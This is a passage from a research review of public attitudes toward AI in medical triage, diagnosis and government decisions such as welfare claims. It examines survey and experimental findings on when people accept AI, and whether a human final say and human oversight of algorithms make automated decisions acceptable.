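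Most respondents expected AI to be less biased (82%) and more consistent (89%) than humans when choosing between competing patients. They valued accuracy, impartiality and consistency in a decision-maker more than empathy. But 73% thought AI would be less likely to consider the nuances of a case, and 62% thought it would dehumanise healthcare. Of the concerns the researchers measured, dehumanisation was the most closely linked to finding AI unacceptable.

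These figures probably overstate support for AI. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues deliberately did not compare AI with a human decision-maker, because earlier studies had found that people usually prefer a human. 87% of respondents also agreed that a transplant committee should be able to override the AI. Even majority support may not be enough, because transplants depend on donors, and about one respondent in ten said that the use of AI would make them less likely to donate their organs.

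Neither rationing nor competition between patients seems strong enough to explain the Aachen result. What patients pictured AI doing could explain more of it. In the experiment by Formosa and colleagues, the app made both diagnosis and allocation decisions alone, and its ratings for the two were close. The Aachen patients probably pictured a doctor using AI to make a diagnosis, but AI sorting patients by itself. Other differences between the studies, such as the country and the use of tick boxes instead of ratings, could also matter.

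### When triage is advice

Most patients surveyed in a Toronto emergency department were open to automated triage that would advise them where to go. Nasser, Morris and colleagues (2024) surveyed 150 patients in May 2023 for *Considerations for emergency department virtual triage*. About 85% would consider using an electronic tool at home to direct them to a walk-in clinic, virtual care, the emergency department or an ambulance. About 71% would be comfortable following its advice to see their family doctor or a virtual emergency service instead of coming in. Another 15% gave other answers, mostly that it would depend on how bad their symptoms were and whether they agreed with the advice.

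The question about using the tool didn't mention AI, which may have raised the figure. Patients would also be free to use the tool or not, and could ignore its advice and come in anyway. The Aachen survey's phrase, "selecting patients", suggests that somebody else makes the choice. In Nasser and colleagues' interviews with another 32 patients, people said the tool would help most with symptoms whose urgency was unclear, and they expected it to get them care faster. Hospital triage can instead make a patient wait while others go ahead.

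Willingness to use such tools doesn't show that they are safe. Nasser and colleagues note that studies of triage tools had found accuracy rates from 49% to 90%, and that some tools underestimated the urgency of up to 15% of cases. Access could also be unequal, since about 38% of the patients over 60 said they would need help to use the tool, compared with 7% of younger adults.

The British public is more cautious about similar advice. In a 2025 survey by the Health Foundation, a British health charity, 49% would be happy to use AI-generated advice for non-urgent care and 32% would not, according to Social Care Today's *health foundation survey on attitudes to tech in health care* (2026). But most were comfortable dealing with the National Health Service (NHS) through an app. Clinical Services Journal's *Public back new NHS App functions, but many remain cautious about AI* reports that 76%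 of respondents in the same survey would be happy to book hospital appointments that way.

Some people already rely on AI when deciding whether to see a doctor. King's Health Partners (2026) reported that 15% of the British public had used a chatbot for health advice instead of contacting a family doctor or another NHS service. Among people who had sought health advice from AI, 21% had decided against professional care because of a chatbot's answer. In those cases the chatbot did part of the triage, although no health service had given it that role.

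These surveys suggest that people accept AI triage more readily when they control it. The size of the effect is unclear because each survey asked a different question, and "advice for non-urgent care" includes much that isn't triage.

### Highlighting features or suggesting a diagnosis

Patients' trust in a diagnosis depends on what the AI gives the doctor and when the doctor looks at it. Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) tested both in two German experiments, reported in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses and methods in advance.

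In the first experiment, in spring 2025, 489 participants imagined being the patient in four eye consultations: a screening for diabetic eye disease, an emergency with a detached retina, a prediction of future health risks and a glaucoma check-up. There were three versions, and each participant read the same one for all four consultations. In the first, the doctor used no AI. In the second, an AI highlighted features in images of the retina, which Schaffernak and colleagues call descriptive support. In the third, the AI also suggested a preliminary diagnosis, which they call diagnostic support. The doctor always made the final diagnosis.

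Participants trusted the medical decisions less when the AI suggested a diagnosis (5.00 out of 7) than when it only highlighted features (5.37). They also found the doctor less trustworthy when the AI suggested a diagnosis (4.93 compared with 5.40). When the AI only highlighted features, trust in the decisions was about the same as without AI (5.28).

Many participants worried that doctors would rely too heavily on the AI. In their written answers, some wanted the doctor to form an opinion before seeing its output, to avoid being "primed by the AI's suggestion". Schaffernak and colleagues tested this idea in a second experiment with 570 people. In some versions the doctor looked at the images and the AI output together, and in others the doctor assessed the images alone first.

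| What the doctor used | Trust, first experiment | Trust, second experiment | Willingness to follow advice, first experiment | Willingness to follow advice, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5.28 | 5.17 | 5.55 | 5.54 |
| Highlighted features, seen with the images | 5.37 | 5.51 | 5.62 | 5.89 |
| Suggested diagnosis, seen with the images | 5.00 | 4.87 | 5.42 | 5.38 |
| Highlighted features, after judging alone | not tested | 5.54 | not tested | 5.84 |
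| Suggested diagnosis, after judging alone | not tested | 5.35 | not tested | 5.67 |

An AI-suggested diagnosis again lowered trust when the doctor saw it alongside the images. When the doctor judged alone first, trust in the two kinds of AI support no longer differed significantly, and participants trusted a decision made with a suggested diagnosis about as much as one made without AI.

The effect on people's stated willingness to follow the doctor's advice was weaker. In the first experiment, the versions didn't differ significantly. In the second, when the doctor saw the AI output with the images, people were significantly less willing to follow the advice if the AI suggested a diagnosis than if it highlighted features (5.38 against 5.89). Having the doctor judge the images alone first may have closed this gap, but the evidence fell just short of significance. All the consultations ended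 with worrying news and advice to act on it, so participants may have wanted to follow the advice to be safe, even if they had doubts about how the doctor had reached the decision.

Participants became warier when the AI went from highlighting features, which helps a doctor gather information, to suggesting a diagnosis, which means drawing a conclusion from that information. This is roughly the point where the Lithuanians wanted less automation in court. But the stage alone can't explain the participants' answers, because they had little objection to the AI suggesting a diagnosis when the doctor had judged alone first.

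In the stories where the doctor judged first, the doctor also told the patient the result before consulting the AI. Some of the reassurance may have come from hearing the doctor commit to a view, so a hospital that changed the order of work without telling patients might not get the same benefit. Having the doctor judge first can also take longer, which would reduce one of the main advantages of using AI.

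The participants were about 25 years old on average, around 70% were women, and most were employees studying part-time. They were a poor match for people with glaucoma, which is more common in later life. Schaffernak and colleagues excluded 15% of respondents in the first experiment and 22% in the second because they misidentified how the doctor had used AI. Including these respondents left the results for trust largely unchanged, but in the first experiment the effect on uniqueness neglect, the worry that a patient's particular circumstances will go unnoticed, was no longer significant.

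### When the doctor and the AI disagree

An earlier German survey also suggests that supervision matters more to patients than the stage of care. For *Use and Control of Artificial Intelligence in Patients Across the Medical Workflow*, Lennartz, Dratsch and colleagues (2021) surveyed 229 patients waiting for scans in Cologne between February and May 2020. On a scale from 1 to 5, patients rated AI in diagnosis at 3.90 if a doctor supervised it and 1.64 if nobody did. The ratings for treatment planning were almost the same, at 3.77 and 1.57.

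Patients' confidence in AI's abilities also varied little by stage. They rated its ability to take a medical history at 3.38, to make an accurate diagnosis at 3.27 and to propose the right treatment at 3.30. But doctors' lead over AI grew from 0.43 points for history-taking to 0.63 for diagnosis and 0.78 for treatment, mainly because patients had more confidence in doctors at the later stages. Patients rated AI above doctors on only one task, planning treatment according to the latest science.

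Lennartz and colleagues also asked patients whose diagnosis should prevail if the doctor and the AI disagreed. Two thirds (67%) chose the doctor, 3% chose the AI, 24% were undecided and 6% didn't answer. The paper's headline figure of 96% for the doctor excludes patients who were undecided or didn't answer.

This was more than two years before ChatGPT's release, and nearly two thirds of the patients had had cancer. Patients in Cologne were less willing to accept AI for more serious diseases, so a healthier group might have been more favourable. Opinions of AI's accuracy may also have improved since. In Aachen, 58% of patients thought doctors and AI made equally many mistakes in diagnosis, and 27% thought doctors made more. Patients there still wanted the doctor to make the diagnosis, so doubts about AI's accuracy can't be the only reason for wanting a doctor in charge.

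Maclean, Aniq and colleagues (2026), in *Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology*, surveyed 162 people attending for scans in London between September 2023 and January 2024. While 64% thought that healthcare should use AI, 71% thought that doctors should be responsible for decisions involving it. Nearly half (48%) wanted AI to check doctors' judgment, and 20% opposed this. Patients can want AI to check a doctor's judgment and still want the doctor to make the final decision. Support for such checks also fits the demand for a second opinion in the experiments by Schaffernak and colleagues.

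### Diagnosis and treatment in the wider population

Hospital patients may think differently from the general public. The Health Foundation's *AI in health care* (2024) drew on a survey of 7,201 people chosen to match the British population. In that survey, 54% supported AI for patient care, such as diagnosing illness and recommending treatment, and a third did not. Social Care Today reports that support was again 54% in the 2025 survey.

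In an experiment within the 2024 survey, half of the respondents read that NHS staff would check the AI's decisions, and half read that staff would not. Net support is the percentage of people happy with a use of AI minus the percentage unhappy. For AI choosing medicines or treatments, it was 15 points with checks and −40 without them. Even for writing letters about appointments and test results, it fell from 39 points to 2 without checks. The 55-point fall for treatment choices was more than twice the 24-point gap between letters and treatment choices when staff checked both.

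A German experiment found almost no difference between people's acceptance of AI in diagnosis and in treatment planning. In *Attitudes Toward AI Usage in Patient Health Care*, Kühne, Jacobsen and colleagues (2025) gave 3,030 people one story about each use. On a scale from 1 (fully in favour) to 7 (complete rejection), the average was 4.3 for diagnosis and 4.4 for treatment planning. The researchers oversampled immigrants and didn't weight the answers, so these averages don't describe the whole country, but the same people judged both uses.

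In Aachen, by contrast, 87% of patients accepted AI in diagnostics and only 55% in treatment decisions. The German stories specified how the AI worked, including how reliable it was and whether it made decisions alone. The Aachen patients had to imagine such details, and "treatment decisions" may have sounded as though AI would decide. If so, the gap partly reflects a preference about how much AI does at each stage, rather than about the stages themselves.

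However, Kühne and colleagues found that letting AI decide alone lowered support for its use in diagnosis by only 0.41 points on the seven-point scale, and making the system untraceable and unmonitored lowered it by 0.86. These effects look small beside the drop in the British survey, perhaps because of the other information in the German stories. People who read only that staff won't check an AI's decisions may assume that nobody will notice its mistakes. They would have less reason to worry if they read that it makes fewer mistakes than doctors and that doctors monitor it.

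Kirchberger (2026), in *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, asked 524 American adults in November 2025 which way of reaching a complex diagnosis they would trust most. Most (63%) chose a doctor relying only on expertise, 27% chose a doctor who diagnosed first and then used AI to confirm the diagnosis, and 8% chose an AI diagnosis that a doctor then reviewed.

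In the second experiment by Schaffernak and colleagues, German participants trusted a doctor who judged first and then used AI at least as much as they trusted a doctor who didn't use it. The American question may have favoured the doctor alone because it forced a choice and mentioned expertise only in that option, much as Fine and colleagues did with their judge. Kirchberger's respondents also came from a commercial online panel, and two thirds were men, so the exact shares are unreliable. But both studies found that people preferred the doctor to form a view before the AI did.

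Automated triage often reverses this order, with software ranking patients before a nurse or doctor has seen them. If a human then reviews the ranking, the arrangement is the one that only 8% of Kirchberger's respondents trusted most. This could be another reason for the low support in Aachen. Patients might mind AI in triage less if a nurse assessed each patient first and then compared the result with the software's ranking. An experiment could vary the order and measure whether the objection to AI triage shrinks, as the objection to a suggested diagnosis did.

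## Which government decisions, and which parts of them, do people accept AI making?

### Comparing tasks is different from comparing stages

Some surveys about courts and hospitals ask the same people about several stages of a case. Research on government more often compares one service with another, or an official with a machine that makes the whole decision. The results show where people accept AI more readily, but rarely at which point in a claim like Maureen's they would want an official to take over.

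An experiment that compares tasks can easily change the stage of the decision too. *Explaining why the computer says no* tested whether people trust a decision more when they can inspect the algorithm behind it or get an explanation of its result. In one story, the authorities denied a visa application, and officials had little discretion, meaning freedom to judge how the rules apply to a case. In the other, the authorities suspected someone of welfare fraud, and officials had a lot of discretion. Explanations increased trust more than access to the algorithm did, but the effects differed between the stories. Discretion might explain the difference, but the stories also involved different services, different potential losses for the person and different stages, since a refusal is a final decision and a suspicion only flags a case for investigation.

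To learn which stages people accept handing to AI, researchers have to keep the decision the same and vary the stage at which the AI stops. Three British studies came close to this. In *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence*, people judged various public-sector decisions and preferred AI to give "input and advice" to human decision-makers rather than decide by itself. They also wanted AI to have considerably less weight than politicians, citizens or experts. This supports the idea that people draw a line just before the final decision. It is weaker evidence about the earlier stages, because "input and advice" could mean anything from a table of statistics to a finished recommendation.

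### Who should write the EU budget?

Starke and Lünich tested that line in April 2019 with 572 people in Germany. Everyone read a short text about the European Union's annual budget and saw the same pie chart of how the money was divided. The texts differed only in the last paragraph, which said either that EU politicians decided on the budget, that an AI system decided alone, or that the politicians passed a budget the AI had suggested (the hybrid version).

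Participants rated each dimension of legitimacy on five-point scales. For input, they rated whether people like them could influence the process, and for throughput, whether the process was fair, satisfactory and appropriate. For output, they rated whether the decision would achieve goals such as protecting the environment and, separately, whether they accepted it. The table shows how far each arrangement scored above or below the politicians.

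| Measure | AI decides alone | AI suggests, politicians decide |
|---|---|---|
| Input legitimacy | −0.49 | −0.26 |
| Throughput legitimacy | −0.35 | −0.07 (not significant) |
| Output: achieving goals | −0.22 | −0.08 (not significant) |
| Output: accepting the decision | −0.35 | +0.03 (not significant) |

Starke and Lünich found that people rated the hybrid about as fair and effective as the existing procedure, but felt that it gave them less of a say. If the researchers had only asked whether people accepted the decision, they would have missed this drawback. A government that wanted to fix it would have to give citizens more influence, because a more accurate AI or a more orderly process would address effectiveness and fairness, where the hybrid had lost little or nothing.

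Participants thought they had little influence even without AI. The politicians scored only 1.90 on input legitimacy, on a scale from 1 to 5. Using AI lowered the score further, and the gap might have been larger for an institution that people felt closer to.

Starke and Lünich suggest that participants thought a recommendation from AI reduced people's influence, even when politicians still passed the budget, because AI seems even more technocratic and remote from voters than EU politicians do. Participants may also have thought that whoever writes the proposal largely determines the result, which is Binns and Veale's concern about the early steps of a decision. Consistent with this, participants rated the hybrid process 4.16 out of 5 for how automated it was, close to the 4.52 for AI alone and far above the 2.11 for politicians alone. Although they saw the hybrid as highly automated, they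 found it about as fair as a process run entirely by politicians.

The results for output are surprising because the budget was identical in all three versions. Starke and Lünich expected people to think AI would achieve the goals better than politicians, but participants thought it would do worse. The difference was small (3.15 for AI against 3.37 for politicians), and AI alone didn't score significantly below the hybrid on this measure.

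The participants were volunteers with an interest in the topic, and 59% had a university-level education. They were judging a political choice about how to spend €160 billion, whereas an officer who handles Maureen's claim applies rules that others have made. Maureen probably doesn't expect other citizens to have a say in her award, but she might expect them to have a say in what counts as a risky claim. Input legitimacy may therefore matter more for the design of the council's software than for its use in any one case.

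### Routine and discretionary tasks

People seem to accept AI more readily when a task leaves little to judgment. Nagtegaal (2021), in *The impact of using algorithms for managerial decisions*, asked 109 Dutch and 126 British public employees how fair they found the procedure when a manager, an algorithm or both together made a workplace decision. Some decisions were simple, such as setting an employee's daily allowance, and others were complex, such as appraising performance.

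*La perception des agents publics au sujet de la justice procédurale*, a summary by Université Laval, reports that public employees thought the procedure fairer when an algorithm made simple decisions, but preferred a manager to be involved in complex ones. They saw managers as subjective and biased in simple decisions, but valued their emotional intelligence in complex ones. They also liked having a manager confirm the algorithm's decision, even a simple one.

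The two accounts differ slightly on complex decisions. Nagtegaal reports that a manager's use of an algorithm can make the procedure for these decisions seem fairer, whereas the summary reports that gain for simple decisions and no harm for complex ones. In both accounts, employees didn't seem to think less of a manager for using the algorithm, which fits the hybrid's throughput score in the EU experiment.

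The contrast between allowances and appraisals is evidence about tasks. Only the comparison between an algorithm alone and one working with a manager is evidence about stages, because it changes whether a human takes part in the final decision. The setting also matters, because an employee may suspect her manager of having favourites and so find an impartial calculation attractive, while Maureen has probably never met the officer who handles her claim.

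As Université Laval points out, a decision can be complex because it is technically complicated or because it depends on values, such as what counts as good work. Calculating housing benefit may be technically complicated, but it leaves an officer little to decide once the facts are known. People will want an officer to do the calculation if technical complexity puts them off, but they may be happy to leave it to software if their objection is to value judgments. The divorce experiment by Yalcin and colleagues favours the second possibility, since emotional complications lowered trust in the algorithm and technical ones did not.

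Some authorities already use a similar distinction. Finland's Legal Register Centre (Oikeusrekisterikeskus) explains in *Automated decision-making* that it automates decisions when the task involves no case-by-case consideration, or when a human has already assessed the parts that do.

In the second situation, a human makes the judgment first and the machine makes the final decision, which reverses the usual hybrid. In Maureen's case, an officer would decide whether her nephew lives with her, and software would then set the award and send the letter without anyone's approval. This should be acceptable to people who mainly want a human to do the judging, but not to people who want a human to have the last word. The EU experiment can't distinguish these two preferences, because its politicians both judged the proposal and had the last word. An experiment could distinguish them by comparing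 the Finnish arrangement with one in which an officer approves the software's proposal.

Governments' use of automated decision systems doesn't show that the public approves of them. Finland's tax administration and its benefits agency, Kela, both make automated decisions, but according to the University of Helsinki's *Digital administration turns citizens into quality controllers*, citizens' views were conspicuously absent when the authorities developed these systems.

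### Checking eligibility and assessing need

An American conjoint experiment, reported in *Bureaucrat or Artificial Intelligence* (Gaozhao and Wright, 2022), comes closest to Maureen's claim. In October 2020, Gaozhao and Wright asked 970 people recruited online to imagine that they had applied for social welfare. A reviewer would check their eligibility and whether the application was complete. Each person chose from three pairs of reviewers. The reviewers were government officials or algorithms with different amounts of training, and the officials also varied by race and gender.

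People were about 10 percentage points more likely to choose an official than an algorithm as a reviewer, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 15 points because only about one profile in seven was an algorithm. Training had a larger effect, with a 30-point advantage for reviewers who had five or six years of it over those who had less than one. If these effects add up, people would choose a well-trained algorithm over a newly hired official. But it isn't clear what five years of training means for an algorithm, and some respondents may have read it as a general sign of quality.

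Respondents seem to have preferred officials because they thought officials more likely to "apply equity", with odds 38% higher than for algorithms. They saw no difference in how consistently the two would apply the rules, and any efficiency advantage they saw in algorithms was too small to be reliable. Consistency was a separate question, so "equity" probably meant something other than applying the same rules to everyone. Respondents may have hoped that an official would make allowances for people in difficult circumstances, but they weren't asked what they meant.

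The preference for a human also depended on who the human was. Black respondents were about 17 points more likely to choose an official than an algorithm, and more than 10 points more likely to choose a Black official than another one. They had no clear preference between an algorithm and an official who wasn't Black. A survey that compares AI with "a human" may therefore not show that people have a particular kind of official in mind.

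This is direct evidence about fact-finding in a welfare claim, but only about that stage, so it can't show whether people would mind AI more or less at other stages. Some respondents may also have thought the reviewer would decide the claim. Gaozhao and Wright often call the reviewers decision-makers.

They also describe the review as monotonous and low-stakes. If it is, their result conflicts with Nagtegaal's, because people preferred a human for a routine task. But the review may seem routine only to the staff who carry it out, since someone can lose her income as a result. The two groups also had different reasons to care, because the public employees were judging how a manager treats staff, while the Americans were imagining their own applications. Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens' acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in public services*, used the same type of experiment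 for permit applications, where people also had to consider accuracy and cost.

People can prefer an official without disliking AI. Schmager, Grøder and colleagues interviewed 20 people about a prototype AI-enabled welfare service in Norway and found generally positive attitudes (*Exploring citizens' stances on AI in public services*).

Researchers in Finland studied how much people care about human involvement in deciding what help a family needs, a task that takes more judgment than checking a form. *AI in the Public Eye* reports that participants read about an automated assessment of needs in child welfare services. The versions differed in what the authorities disclosed about the algorithm and in how far humans were involved in the decision. *Algorithmic governance* (2025) reports that 842 senior public administrators and a representative sample of 3,245 citizens took part. Both disclosure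 and human discretion increased perceived legitimacy.

Disclosure and human discretion both had larger effects among administrators than among citizens. The researchers had expected disclosure to matter more to citizens, because they thought the public would value openness more. They had also expected citizens to be more reluctant than civil servants to leave decisions to an algorithm. The larger effect of human discretion among administrators fits poorly with that second expectation but doesn't refute it. Citizens could be more sceptical of every version, including those with a human in charge, and still react less to the difference between them.

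The Finnish experiment shows that people want human discretion in a decision based on an automated assessment. This is evidence about the level of automation people accept, not the stages, because the experiment didn't test whether they would rather automate the assessment or another part of the work. It is still useful for Maureen's claim, because deciding whether her nephew lives with her also takes judgment about a household.

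### What this predicts for Maureen's claim

The table gives a prediction for each stage of the housing-benefit claim. "Direct" means people judged this stage of a welfare application. "Partial" means they judged the same stage of a different government decision. The other predictions are based on evidence from courts or hospitals, or are guesses.

| Stage | Likely reaction to AI | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
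| Triage: scoring the claim for risk | Resistance if a high score brings extra checks | Borrowed from hospital triage |
| Fact-finding: collecting documents | Acceptance | Borrowed from the Lithuanian court survey |
| Fact-finding: checking eligibility | Moderate preference for an officer | Direct: Gaozhao and Wright |
| Recommendation: proposing an amount | Acceptance if an officer decides | Partial: Starke and Lünich; *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence* |
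| Final decision: setting the award | Resistance, but less if the facts are undisputed | Partial: the same two sources; Nagtegaal for simple decisions |
| Implementation: paying the money | Acceptance of ordinary payments | A guess |

The reviewers in Gaozhao and Wright's study checked both whether applications were complete and whether applicants were eligible. Checking for a missing bank statement is routine, but deciding whether a nephew lives in the flat takes judgment and could reduce the award. If people distinguish between simple and complex tasks here as they do in the workplace, the 10-point preference for officials could be an average of near-indifference about the first task and a strong objection to the second. A council could then automate much of the checking with little resistance, provided it sent disputes over who lives in a household to an officer.

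The prediction for triage is less certain because a hospital queue differs from a fraud check. Patients in Aachen may have feared waiting longer for care, whereas Maureen would mainly face more questions. She might object less than they did because the stakes seem lower, or she might object more because a high score means being treated as a suspect.

Triage by algorithm can also do a lot of good, but that doesn't settle whether people find it legitimate. Child protection agencies in the United States can't visit every family reported to them, and most children they confirm as victims for the first time had an earlier report that nobody investigated. In a field experiment with a sample of 4,681, *Better Together* (2025) tested a tool that gave a risk score to the teams who choose which families to investigate. The teams could consult it for a random share of the families, and child injuries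 fell by 29%. This is a strong reason to use the tool, but the trial measured injuries, not whether parents thought the agency had a right to score them. The Finnish findings suggest that people would find an arrangement like this one, where the team keeps its discretion, more legitimate than one where the score alone triggers an investigation.

The evidence on the final decision is mixed. The EU experiment suggests that people will object if software decides alone, but it concerned a budget, which is almost entirely a matter of judgment. Maureen's award is closer to the daily allowance in the workplace study. Once an officer has settled the question about her nephew, the rules largely determine the amount, and she may prefer a calculation that is done the same way for everybody. If the software also settled the question about her nephew, the decision would be more like an appraisal, and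 she would probably want an officer to make it.

Few people are likely to mind a computer transferring money that the council has already agreed to pay. Stopping a payment or reclaiming an old one is different, even though an office may file it under the same heading, because it requires a new decision, with its own fact-finding, that the recipient's circumstances have changed or that they were paid too much. If nobody at the council reviews that decision, the recipient may be the first person able to notice a mistake, and they can only do so if they understand how the software reached its conclusion.

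## Does a human final say make AI acceptable?

Governments that use AI to make decisions about people often promise that an official will have the final say. This seems to reassure people, who generally rate hybrid human-AI judges and AI-assisted doctors well above machines that decide alone. But an official who can override the software might study every case or hardly look at any. *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2023) tested how much this difference matters to people.

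### Four ways of sharing a decision

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach recruited 1,598 people in the United States through MTurk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person read descriptions of three public decisions. In one, police decided whether to search everyone in a small area of a city for weapons, based on the risk of violent assaults there. In another, a school admissions board accepted or rejected an applicant, based on the applicant's chance of graduating. In the third, an immigration authority chose where to place a refugee, based on the refugee's chance of finding work.

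Each participant was randomly assigned one of four procedures and read about it in all three stories. In the first, a human official analysed the case and decided. In the second, an algorithm analysed the case, but the official always made their own analysis before deciding. In the third, the official usually relied on the algorithm's analysis and only sometimes made their own. In the fourth, the algorithm decided and no human could override it. The second and third procedures therefore used an algorithm but left the final say to a human.

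The table shows how fair people found each procedure, from 1 (very unfair) to 7 (very fair).

| Procedure | Police searches | School admission | Refugee placement | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human always makes a separate analysis | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 | 5.20 |
| Human alone | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 | 4.89 |
| Human usually follows the machine | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 | 4.84 |
| Machine alone | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 | 4.64 |

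On average, people rated the procedure with two separate analyses the fairest and the machine alone the least fair. Both results were statistically significant, but the differences were small. These two procedures differed by 0.56 points, about a third of a standard deviation if we use the 1.55 points Hermstrüwer and Langenbach assumed when they calculated how small an effect they could detect. A randomly chosen rating of the double analysis would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the machine alone only about 60% of the time, counting ties as half. A human alone scored just 0.25 points higher than a machine alone.

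All four averages were above 4, the midpoint of the scale, and Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suggest that people found every procedure acceptably fair. That may overstate acceptance, because someone can think a procedure slightly fair and still oppose its use. The sample probably raised the ratings too, because men and people with more education gave higher ratings. Of the participants, 63% were men and nearly four in five had at least a four-year degree. Opinions may also have changed since the experiment, which Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022) reported in a discussion paper in May of that year, before ChatGPT was released.

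### Two analyses seem more accurate than one

People may have preferred the double analysis because they expected it to be more accurate. After each story, participants rated how accurate the decision-maker's assessment would be. The average rating was 5.20 out of 7 when a human always made a separate analysis, 5.01 when the human usually followed the machine, 4.90 for a human alone and 4.83 for a machine alone.

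Hermstrüwer and Langenbach used a mediation analysis to estimate how much people's beliefs about accuracy explained the differences in fairness ratings between procedures. They first estimated how much a procedure changed those beliefs, then how much the beliefs changed fairness ratings among people who read about the same procedure. Multiplying the two estimates gives the part of the difference in fairness explained by beliefs about accuracy, and the rest must have other causes.

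Beliefs about accuracy explained a considerable part of the double analysis's advantage over a human alone, but no significant part of the machine's disadvantage. People thought the machine would be about as accurate as the human but still found it less fair.

These estimates don't prove that beliefs about accuracy caused the fairness ratings, since people might have assumed a procedure was accurate because they liked it. That is less likely to explain the result for the machine alone, because people disliked that procedure without thinking it much less accurate.

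The double analysis also saves no work, because the official does everything an official working alone would do and the agency has to run the software as well. The extra work can still be worthwhile if it produces better decisions, but an agency that buys software to cut staff costs will be more interested in the procedure where the official usually follows the machine.

### An official who mostly follows the machine

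People rated an official who usually followed the machine almost as fair as one who worked alone (4.84 against 4.89), and the difference was not statistically significant. An agency could hand most of its analysis to software, keep an official who seldom checked it, and apparently lose very little perceived fairness. Public opinion may therefore put little pressure on agencies to maintain real oversight.

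The results behind the average differed across the three decisions, though. For school admissions, people rated a board that usually followed the machine significantly less fair than a board that did its own analysis (4.86 against 5.15). For refugee placement, the ratings hardly differed. For police searches, the officer who usually followed the machine scored higher than the officer who worked alone, although this difference could be due to chance.

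People's opinion of the human seems to matter here. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suggest that police violence, including the murder of George Floyd in 2020, had reduced trust in officers' judgment. In the school story, a whole board interviewed the applicant, so relying on software may have seemed a greater loss. But Hermstrüwer and Langenbach also cite a survey by Marcinkowski and colleagues in which students thought an algorithm would make fairer university admissions decisions than a human committee.

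The near-tie could also result from two small effects that cancel out. People expected the official who usually followed the machine to be slightly more accurate than a human alone. When Hermstrüwer and Langenbach controlled for this expectation, the procedure was rated slightly less fair than a human alone, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. People may have rated the procedure higher for using more information and lower because the official paid less attention. The experiment could also have missed a real drop in perceived fairness of one or two tenths of a point.

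The participants seemed to care how much work the official did. The average fairness rating was 0.20 points higher when an official usually followed the machine than when the machine decided alone, and another 0.36 points higher when the official always made a separate analysis. Most of the benefit of adding a human therefore came from the human's work on each case rather than from the power to override.

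It is less clear that people saw the lighter review as nominal, meaning that the official could overrule the software but in practice would not catch its mistakes. In the story, the official would "sometimes" make a separate analysis and had discretion over the decision. A reader could reasonably imagine an experienced officer who checks the doubtful cases and leaves the easy ones to the software, which might be a sensible use of her time. Nothing in the story suggested that she chose the wrong cases to check or was too busy to choose.

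The results therefore show that people tolerate light review, but they don't show whether people would tolerate review they knew to be useless. The same uncertainty applies to Chen and colleagues' finding that even minimal human review closed the fairness gap in court. An experiment could test this by telling some participants how the official chooses which cases to examine and what share of the software's errors she finds.

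### Do reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Suppose software assesses 1,000 housing-benefit claims and gets 50 wrong. An officer who re-examines a random tenth of the claims will see about five of the errors, and the other 45 will stand however careful she is. A colleague who reviews all 1,000 claims, but sees the software's answer first, may do no better. If he agrees with the software in 40 of the 50 wrong cases, he corrects ten errors. If he also wrongly overrules it in 2% of the 950 claims it got right, he adds 19, leaving 59 errors instead of the original 50.

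The numbers are invented, but researchers have found both problems in practice. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policies that call for human oversight. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require that human involvement be meaningful. Green argues that people are bad at the oversight these policies rely on. Officials often defer to advice they should reject, and when they do overrule an algorithm, they often make the decision worse.

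Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite a bail experiment by Green and Yiling Chen as an example of harmful overruling. People who were given an algorithm's risk assessments were more likely to depart from them against Black defendants and in favor of White ones. Giving a human the final say can therefore bring prejudice back into a decision, even when the software was meant to reduce it.

Experts also defer to AI. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists classified mammograms after seeing a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists classified 82% correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. Even the most experienced group failed to correct more than half of the wrong suggestions. Radiologists might be more careful with real patients,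 although they would also have less time.

One of Green's explanations is lack of time. He told the *Financial Times* that human overseers have many cases and a tight schedule (quoted in Ford School, 2025). An officer who overrules the software has to find out why it was wrong and perhaps defend her choice to a manager, while agreeing takes one click. If the software is usually right, she will also get little practice at spotting its errors.

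Green's second criticism is that oversight rules make bad algorithms look legitimate. An agency can answer objections to its software by pointing to the official in charge, and then blame that official when something goes wrong. The American fairness ratings make this more worrying, because if people feel almost as comfortable with light review as with a human working alone, an agency can gain legitimacy from a safeguard that protects nobody, and the public will have little reason to complain until the mistakes are discovered.

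One possible reply to Green is that oversight sometimes works. He discusses a case in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault produced some wrong risk scores for families reported to a child-welfare hotline. Call screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. They had other information about each family, so they could notice when a score didn't fit. An officer who sees only a summary written by the software has nothing to check it against.

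Another reply is that a human with an algorithm can do better than a human without one. In the child protection trial that *Better Together* reported, injuries fell when teams could consult a risk score. This is good evidence for giving people algorithmic advice, but it doesn't show that the teams corrected the algorithm's mistakes. A 2024 review by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments found that, on average, humans and AI together did better than humans alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Where the AI was better than the human, adding the human tended to make the results worse.

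The justification for a human final say therefore changes over time. While officials judge cases better than the software, their power to override it should raise accuracy if they use it well. Once the software is better, the same power may lower accuracy, and an agency that keeps it needs another reason. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue that people in these systems do many jobs besides correcting errors, such as taking responsibility for a decision or slowing it down. An official may do one of these jobs well and another badly, so the professors want lawmakers to specify which one the human should do.

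A third reply is that agencies should improve poor review. They could give officers more time, or have them form a view before seeing the software's answer, as the eye doctors did in the German stories. Patients trusted that arrangement more, but the experiments didn't measure whether doctors made fewer mistakes, so an agency would still have to check whether its officers did.

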